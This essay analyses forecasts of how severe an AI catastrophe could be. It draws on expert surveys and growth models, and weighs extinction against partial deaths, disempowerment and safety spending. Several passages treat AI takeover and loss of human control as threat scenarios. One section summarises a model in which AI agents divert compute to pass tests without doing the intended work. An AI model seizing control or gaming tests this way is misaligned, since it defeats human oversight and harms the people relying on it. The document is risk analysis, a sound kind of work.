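Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so any probabilities for its severity have to come from people's guesses. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected one of the largest sets of these guesses. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In one question, respondents suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, which gives something close to a full severity distribution.

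The table shows the answers from 2016, which appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and from the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, which come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.)

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 29% |
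| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The average forecast has a single peak, at "on balance good". Two thirds of the probability of a bad effect is in the milder category, "on balance bad". How much that category adds to the expected loss depends on how severe an outcome respondents had in mind. If it is on average half as severe as the extreme category, the two add the same amount. If it is a tenth as severe, it adds only a sixth of the total, and a model that counts only extinction would miss fairly little.

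AI Impacts conducted its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. When asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. This question covers only the worst outcomes, so the five-way question is a better guide to the shape.

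Researchers in the latest survey also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 83% for false information such as deepfakes, around 70% for dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures suggest that more researchers worry about harms most people would survive than about a takeover. But concern mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be, so the figures don't show how likely each level of harm is.

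### What individual researchers expect

An average forecast may not show how each person spread probability across outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. AI Impacts concludes that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare.

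Many researchers take both extremes seriously, but their forecasts don't necessarily have two peaks. Someone who answered 15%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% across five ordered outcomes would have some probability at each end and one peak in between. A direct test would count the respondents who gave the middle less probability than each side, which can't be done from published averages.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of a wide spread of answers but says that expecting a neutral outcome makes little sense. If machines did everything better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see how the effect could be small. Respondents may have meant that large gains and large losses would roughly cancel, or they may not have taken that definition seriously. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest survey gave very different dates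 in response to two questions about nearly the same thing. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect an even chance of every occupation being automated until 2098.

### Forecasts with a death toll

The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions, with a date and a number of deaths. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) debated threats to humanity. The experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel about AI killing at least a tenth of the world's people. Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article gives the median answers.

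| By 2100 | AI kills at least 10% of people (2026 panel) | AI kills everyone (2022 tournament) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| Superforecasters | 2.4% | 0.38% | 2 points |

Superforecasters' estimates imply that extinction makes up only about 16% of the chance of a disaster on this scale, while the curve for past wars would imply about 30%. Nearly all of the other roughly 84% in the superforecasters' estimates must be for disasters that leave some people alive. If those disasters killed 30% of people on average, they would account for about 60% of expected deaths, and a model with only an extinction term would leave those deaths out.

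The subtraction is rough, since it compares different groups of people four years apart, and the difference between two medians need not be the median difference. For superforecasters, the conclusion could hold despite a fairly large error, because the gap would disappear only if the 2026 group had put extinction at more than six times the tournament's figure. For experts, the gap is much less reliable. If the tournament's experts were more worried about AI than the 2026 panel, they would have given a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity more than a 5% chance, and the gap would be larger than 2 points.

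These forecasts also include futures in which powerful AI never arrives or arrives slowly. When the institute told forecasters to assume rapid progress, both optimists and pessimists roughly doubled their probabilities. A planner deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know the risk if it is adopted, so the figures in the table are probably too low to use as Jones's δ.

The participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI made worse, and uncontrolled AI that turned on humanity. One thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, even if AI helped. RAND's team expected most of these disasters to leave survivors, which fits the superforecasters' low figure for extinction.

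### Two camps and one average

Experts may disagree about the risk because they have different ideas about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about it were the least worried. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), summarise the two camps he identified. One sees AI as a tool people can control and gives a low probability of disaster, and the other sees it as an agent they can't control and gives a high one.

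Averaging the forecasts of two such camps can produce a distribution with two peaks, even if no individual forecast has two. The numbers here are invented and use the five outcomes from the AI Impacts question.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees AI as a tool | 35% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Someone who sees AI as an agent | 0% | 5% | 15% | 45% | 35% |
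| Average of the two | 17.5% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 17.5% |

If a group is split into optimists and pessimists, its average forecast can dip in the middle even though each person expects one kind of result, with some spread around it. The 2023 averages have no such dip, so if conference authors form two camps, the pessimistic one is probably small or fairly mild. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, which run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale. That looks more like a continuous range of opinion than two clusters.

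A planner might still be right to use a two-peaked average, because someone who doesn't know which camp is correct should give some probability to each. The planner then has to decide how much to trust each camp, and counting its members is a poor way to do that. Field's result might be a reason to give more weight to people who have studied AI safety, but it might also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

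Some individual forecasts have two peaks. Levin, for example, puts 8% probability on between 1% and 99% of people being killed. Greenblatt, by contrast, expects about half the deaths in an AI takeover to come from cases where some people survive. Both have thought about the question in detail, and averaging their forecasts would lose the reasons for their disagreement.

### Categories without an outer edge

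The categories in a questionnaire can also create peaks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the most likely death toll from an AI disaster is around 10 million, with less probability on tolls further away in either direction. In more exact terms, the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 100,000 and a billion deaths. A questionnaire offers four categories, and the forecaster's answers are:

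| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 31% |
| 1 to 10 million | 19% |
| 10 to 100 million | 19% |
| Over 100 million | 31% |

The forecaster's distribution has one peak in the middle. The outer categories are larger only because they are open-ended, which makes this look like a forecast of either a small disaster or an enormous one. If the questionnaire continued in tenfold steps, the range from 100 million to a billion would get 15%, and the next range 9%.

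The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a scale of this kind, with no upper limit on its "catastrophic" category. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says they spread their probability over this category and the middle of the scale, and interprets this as uncertainty about how large the harm would be. A high probability in the top category would not show whether the distribution peaks at extinction.

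The five AI Impacts categories also have open ends, which should make a large share at either extreme more likely. Yet "extremely bad" received the smallest share. This is only mild evidence against a separate peak at the bad end, because "on balance bad" has no fixed width and could include anything from slower wage growth to a world war.

### What people mean by doom

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that p(doom) generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. Globaia counts at least four different questions that people answer when they give a p(doom), including whether AI will kill everyone and whether things will go very badly. Figures for the same person may also be hard to compare. Growiec and Prettner put Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at about 50%, whereas Axios gives his more recent estimate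 as 10–20%.

The AI Impacts question on extinction has the same problem, because it also includes disempowerment. The median answer is 10%, but a planner with γ = 2 and a cutoff of 4.9% can't tell from that figure whether to adopt AI. Suppose half of the 10% is extinction, and the other half is a future in which AI rules but everyone lives for ever at today's average American living standard. That future has a severity of 0.12 for Jones's planner, so the expected loss is 5.6% and the planner refuses. If only a fifth of the 10% is extinction, the expected loss is 3% and the planner adopts.

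Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way AI Impacts frames the question. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that every respondent who finished the survey answered two of four versions of the question about outcomes like extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The similar answers make it less likely that one badly worded question caused the result. They could also mean that researchers treat every version as a general question about how worried they are, in which case the answers are little evidence of what they think about extinction in particular.

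Experts can disagree widely even when they are given the same definition. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said too little is known to give an estimate.

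### How much weight the numbers can bear

The people surveyed are experts in building AI systems, which gives them little special knowledge of how many people would survive a pandemic or a war with machines. Portfolio adds that the AI Impacts sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws names. The response rate was 10%, so the people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and says that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these experts don't agree on anything.

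Superforecasters have the advantage of a track record, and the Forecasting Research Institute also checks its participants' predictions about AI as events unfold. But only settled questions can be checked, so nobody can yet score a forecast about extinction in 2100, or about the chance that a disaster would kill 40% of the population and no more.

The surveys should change a planner's mind only a little. Suppose a planner sees a 50% chance that AI disasters are nearly all-or-nothing and a 50% chance that they spread over many severities. Researchers might well give the single-humped answers of 2023 in either case, since they have no way to observe which is true. If the chance of such answers is 60% when disasters are all-or-nothing and 80% when they are not, the survey should raise the planner's probability of a wide spread only from 50% to 57%. Both likelihoods are made up, but they would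 have to be much further apart for the survey to settle the matter, and that would require researchers to be good at predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

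## Growth models with more than two outcomes

Surveys cannot establish how bad an AI disaster would be, but a planner can put several severities into a growth model and see whether the decision changes. Jones's model has a single chance of immediate extinction. Some economists have built models in which people can die after a delay, a disaster can destroy only part of the economy, or AI can be introduced one industry at a time.

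### Four steps to catastrophe

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner split the probability of catastrophe into four steps:

- **p₁:** transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every kind of paid work better than people.
- **p₂:** AI takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. (This includes a benevolent AI, unlike the takeovers discussed earlier.)
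- **p₃:** the AI's goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- **p₄:** the AI's goals are good at first, but it does not correct them when circumstances change.

Catastrophe follows either from bad goals or from good goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The remaining 81% consists of a 50% chance of no transformative AI, a 25% chance that people stay in charge of it, and a 6% chance that a well-meaning AI runs the economy and growth explodes. Another of the paper's illustrations assumes that AI is certain to arrive and sets p₂ and p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%. Its p(doom) is nearly the same, at 20%, but people stay in charge 70% of the time.

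The tree can also show where reducing risk would help most. Starting from 50% everywhere, lowering p₂ to 40% cuts p(doom) by 3.75 percentage points, while lowering either p₃ or p₄ to 40% cuts it by only 1.25 points. But keeping people in charge prevents explosive growth in this model, because growth explodes only if AI makes the decisions at machine speed.

The paper describes five ways for things to go wrong once AI is in charge.

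| What goes wrong | When people die |
|---|---|
| The AI values nothing that people need | At once |
| It provides some of what people need but leaves out something vital, such as fresh water | When it finds a way to produce the rest without it |
| It also provides something lethal, such as a new addictive drug | When the lethal product appears |
| Side effects of growth build up, such as pollution or a loss of purpose | At an unpredictable date, with the risk rising over time |
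| The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it | Perhaps never, if they can rebuild |

Because the planner discounts the future, these delays produce intermediate severities even if everyone eventually dies. In the paper's main example, the planner tolerates a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction but a 1.2% chance of extinction after 50 years, so the delayed extinction is a little under a quarter as bad. In Jones's model with γ = 2, extinction after 50 years of 10% growth would have a severity of 0.38, and after 100 years, 0.14. His planner would even choose certain extinction over a future without AI, as long as the extinction came at least 152 years later. Without discounting, extinction at any date would be worse than no extinction.

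Growiec and Prettner's model has a much lower cutoff for acceptable immediate risk than Jones's, but much of the gap comes from how they measure utility. Their cutoff is 0.28% with γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both give 0.28%. The published tables match a starting consumption of about 47,000 units. This looks like today's consumption in dollars, with utility falling to zero at one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only this value to 6 raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

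Their case for more safety spending is more robust, because it uses log utility, which implies a value of about 11. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a value of 6, the planner would still give up about 80%.

### What the tree leaves out

Doom in this model means either extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the welfare calculations give both a value of zero. That is reasonable if disempowerment leaves only a few captives with no future. But if people lived comfortably under AI rule, the loss to Jones's planner would be 12%, about an eighth of the loss from extinction.

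The tree also leaves out accidents and misuse, so Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the total risk is higher than their figures. An AI that people still control carries no existential risk in their model, although somebody could use it to design a virus. How much this matters depends on how likely people are to stay in control.

To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, the paper sets p₁ at 20% and the other three steps at 10%. This leaves an 18% chance of powerful AI in human hands. If misuse then had a 10% chance of killing half of humanity, it would add 0.9 percentage points to the expected share of humanity killed, more than twice the original 0.38%. With every step at 50%, the same assumption would add 1.25 points to a p(doom) of 19%. So leaving out misuse distorts the forecasts of people who think takeover unlikely proportionally much more than those of pessimists.

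Even an AI with broadly good intentions could produce an intermediate outcome. An AI that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by birth control or killing. One that maximised total welfare might prefer an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. The paper discusses both cases, but the formula for p(doom) includes neither.

### Damage to part of the economy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In their model, the economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, it causes damage every year in each sector that uses it, and the damage is greater when the technology is more capable. Each of these sectors then has a probability η of being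 stuck with the new technology, and otherwise can go back to the old one.

The planner learns over time, because every year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. A sector should switch when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The old and new technologies have qualities Q_O and Q_N, which grow at rates g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate. The new technology produces αQ_N in the sector and would do δQ_N of damage a year. The parameter μ is the belief that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. The bracket is a stuck sector's loss, which is the whole future output of the old technology minus the new technology's output net of damage.

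As an invented example, suppose AI initially produces 20% more than the old technology, with growth of 4% a year against 2%, and the discount rate is 5%. The planner thinks there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives at a rate of 10% a year, and half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. The planner should adopt AI only in sectors where the damage would be less than about 1.06 times AI's output. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 4%, AI's advantage has grown to 47%, and the damage limit for adoption has risen to 2.4 times AI's output. If every sector could switch back, all of them should adopt AI immediately.

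This result has no counterpart in a model where extinction is the only disaster, since nobody can go back afterwards. Faster growth raises the risk that Jones's planner accepts, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can instead slow adoption if the damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology and a short delay matters little when the future is so valuable.

Their planner is risk-neutral and measures all damage in goods. With linear utility, a year of life is worth only one year's consumption, a sixth of Jones's estimate, so the model suits cyberattacks better than pandemics. They acknowledge that trading damage against consumption one for one may be wrong for existential risk.

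In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. The more they divert in total, the more likely it is that an event destroys part of the economy's output. A 10% chance of losing half of output and a 5% chance of losing everything both leave expected output at 95% of its no-loss level, and agents respond to them in the same way.

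The prospect of a loss also makes honest work less rewarding, while the agent's test score keeps its value. Agents then divert more, which makes the loss more likely. A planner in such an economy couldn't estimate the severity and the probability separately, because the probability rises with the severity of the possible loss. The economy may settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply only the low level "for now". This is weak evidence, since the language models were in effect judging how systems like themselves would behave. Pinter's model also has just one size of loss. In a multi-year version, the loss reduces AI capacity, and with it diversion, until saving rebuilds the capacity. A single extinction term leaves out this kind of recoverable disaster.

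*Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a distribution of loss sizes, which is exponential in the simplest case. If the average loss were $10 billion, the chance of a loss above $100 billion would then be about one in 22,000. On the curve fitted to past wars between states, by contrast, the chance of exceeding a given size falls to about 30% of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size. An exponential curve therefore almost rules out very large disasters, much as an extinction term rules out small ones.

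The definition of a loss is also open to dispute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines welfare as human utility plus λ times the utility of an AI economy, where λ is between 0 and 1 (and unrelated to the λ in the adoption rule above). Economic data cannot settle the value of λ, which is 0 if AI is only a tool and 1 if AIs are humanity's descendants. If λ is 1, a collapse in human consumption is acceptable provided the AI economy is valuable enough. Suppose the AIs that replaced people produced as much utility as people would have. Human extinction would then have a severity of 1 if λ = 0, 0.5 if λ = 0.5, and 0 if λ = 1.

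### Several outcomes in Jones's model

Jones's one-off model can include several bad outcomes without any new equations, because his cutoff applies to the expected loss. The calculations below apply his model but do not appear in his papers. They use γ = 2, a ceiling on utility of 7 and an effective discount rate of 2%. As before, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with successful AI, so the planner adopts if the expected loss is below 4.9%.

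| Bad outcome | Value of the future | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 100% |
| Half of humanity dies, and the survivors enjoy AI growth | 170.8 | 50% |
| Nobody dies, but people lose control and live for ever at today's average consumption | 300 | 12% |

Suppose extinction has a 2% chance, and each of the other two outcomes has a 10% chance if it is possible.

| Risks the planner counts | Expected loss | Decision |
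|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | Adopt |
| Extinction, and half of humanity dying | 7% | Refuse |
| Extinction, and comfortable disempowerment | 3.2% | Adopt |
| All three | 8.2% | Refuse |

A planner who counted only extinction would adopt in every row, wrongly in two of them. Entering the chance of any catastrophe as δ would instead give the wrong decision in the third row, where a 12% chance of catastrophe produces an expected loss of only 3.2%.

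With a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of something else, the planner would adopt AI only if that other outcome destroyed less than 28.8% of welfare. The death of half of humanity would destroy more than that if nobody replaced the dead. But if the population gap closed at 2% a year while the survivors enjoyed AI growth, the share lost would be about 25%. The expected loss across both outcomes would then be 4.5%, and the planner would adopt AI.

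The loss from comfortable disempowerment is well below the 28.8% threshold, because the planner values consumption but not control. To reach it, losing control would have to be as bad for each person as permanently losing 53% of today's average consumption, on top of missing out on growth. Some people might give up that much to keep self-government, but others certainly wouldn't.

Risk aversion greatly changes these results. The next table shows the highest probability of each outcome that the planner would accept if that outcome were the only risk.

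| Risk aversion γ | Everyone dies | Half die, the rest enjoy AI growth | Comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 36% | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.8% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 27% |

Even the most cautious of the three planners would accept a chance of more than one in four that humanity permanently loses control of its future, because utility has an upper limit. When γ is 3, people who stay at today's average forever lose only 7% of what successful AI would bring.

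If successful AI also halves mortality, the cutoff is 29%, and the planner with γ = 2 adopts in all four rows of the decision table. The severity of disempowerment is then 34% instead of 12% if the people under AI rule miss out on the extra years, but the expected loss from all three risks together is only about 10%.

### Greenblatt's and Levin's forecasts

Greenblatt originally estimated that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and would kill about half of humanity on average. Dividing the 4.9% cutoff by the severity of a takeover gives the highest takeover probability that a planner with γ = 2 would accept.

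| What counts as a loss | Average severity of a takeover | Highest acceptable probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 25% | About 20% |
| All deaths | About 50% | About 10% |
| All deaths, and survivors who stay at today's average consumption | 57% | 8.5% |
| Any loss of human control, as bad as extinction | 100% | 4.9% |

Counting only extinction therefore doubles the takeover risk that the planner accepts. Greenblatt's later, more pessimistic figures imply about a 32% chance of extinction and 56% of people dying, and they reduce the first two answers to about 15% and 9%.

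On Levin's forecast, a binary term misses only about an eighth of the expected loss, giving 29% instead of 33%. This doesn't change the decision when γ = 2 and lives don't get longer, because both figures are far above the 4.9% threshold.

The error matters more for someone who accepts the shape of one of these forecasts but thinks AI is much safer overall. With Levin's shape, a planner who counts only extinction will wrongly adopt AI if the probability of extinction is between 4.3% and 4.9%. With Greenblatt's shape, the range is 2.4% to 4.9%. Few people can estimate the chance of extinction precisely enough for Levin's narrow range to matter, but many cautious forecasts would fall in Greenblatt's.

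### Spending on safety when the dangers differ

A planner who expects AI to arrive regardless has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models this with one extinction probability that falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here x is spending per person, N is the number of people, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The baseline has a 1% risk arriving after ten years, half of which is removable. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. If a life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

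Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen parameters. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or money hardly reduced it.

He names two quite different dangers, people who use AI to create a deadly virus and a superintelligence that escapes human control. An article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school presents the same two as his worst cases, in which everyone dies. In the spending model, the two dangers share a single δ, and each dollar spent reduces both.

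Adding disasters that leave survivors to the model raises the best level of safety spending. Under Greenblatt's forecast, deaths in these disasters double the expected loss, so the best level is 23.2% of GDP, the figure Jones gives for twice the baseline risk. Under Levin's forecast, the same equations give about 17%. Both figures assume that one safety programme works equally well against every kind of disaster.

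Separate programmes change the answer in the other direction. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from misuse and half from takeover, and each needs its own spending that is as effective as in the baseline. The best total spending then falls from 15.8% to about 13.4% of GDP and leaves a risk of 0.81% instead of 0.67%, so each dollar reduces risk by less than in the single-term model.

Assuming separate programmes seems closer to the truth, because blocking one path to catastrophe reduces the risk only on that path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, so research on giving AI the right goals might do nothing to prevent it. Tighter access to dangerous biological tools would not stop a company from gradually handing its decisions to AI.

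The next table compares three measures that are assumed to cost the same. The reductions are invented, and the figures show how many percentage points each measure takes off the expected loss.

| Measure | Extinction term only | One term for all catastrophes | Each outcome at its own severity | Loss of control counted as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research cuts extinction from 2% to 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
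| Biosecurity cuts the chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity from 10% to 8% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Laws that keep people in charge cut comfortable disempowerment from 10% to 5% | 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 5 |

If the model has only an extinction term, the planner would fund alignment research and ignore biosecurity and the laws. If it has a single term for all catastrophes, a percentage point of risk counts the same for each, so the planner would start with the laws. If each outcome has its own severity, the planner would start with biosecurity, unless they think losing control is as bad as dying.

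The distribution of losses also affects who can pay for them. An insurer that expects to pay out $1 billion a year needs little more than that if the claims are small and steady, but it needs $100 billion if it faces a 1% chance each year of a single claim that size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become concentrated in rare, enormous claims like this. Selling more policies would then stop spreading the risk, because one disaster could outweigh all the other claims. Insurance premiums could still give companies a reason to avoid moderate disasters, but no premium could cover extinction.

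Regulators who expect partial and reversible damage can do more than adopt or refuse a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show that private firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and that a tax set separately for each sector can correct this. If regulators can't set separate taxes, they can at least ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. Preserving the old way of doing things also has value because it lowers η, the chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology.

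A single term also leaves out the benefit of measures that only make a disaster less deadly. If a stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment halved the deaths in the pandemic from the table, the expected loss would fall by 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the planner would gain by eliminating the 2% chance of extinction.
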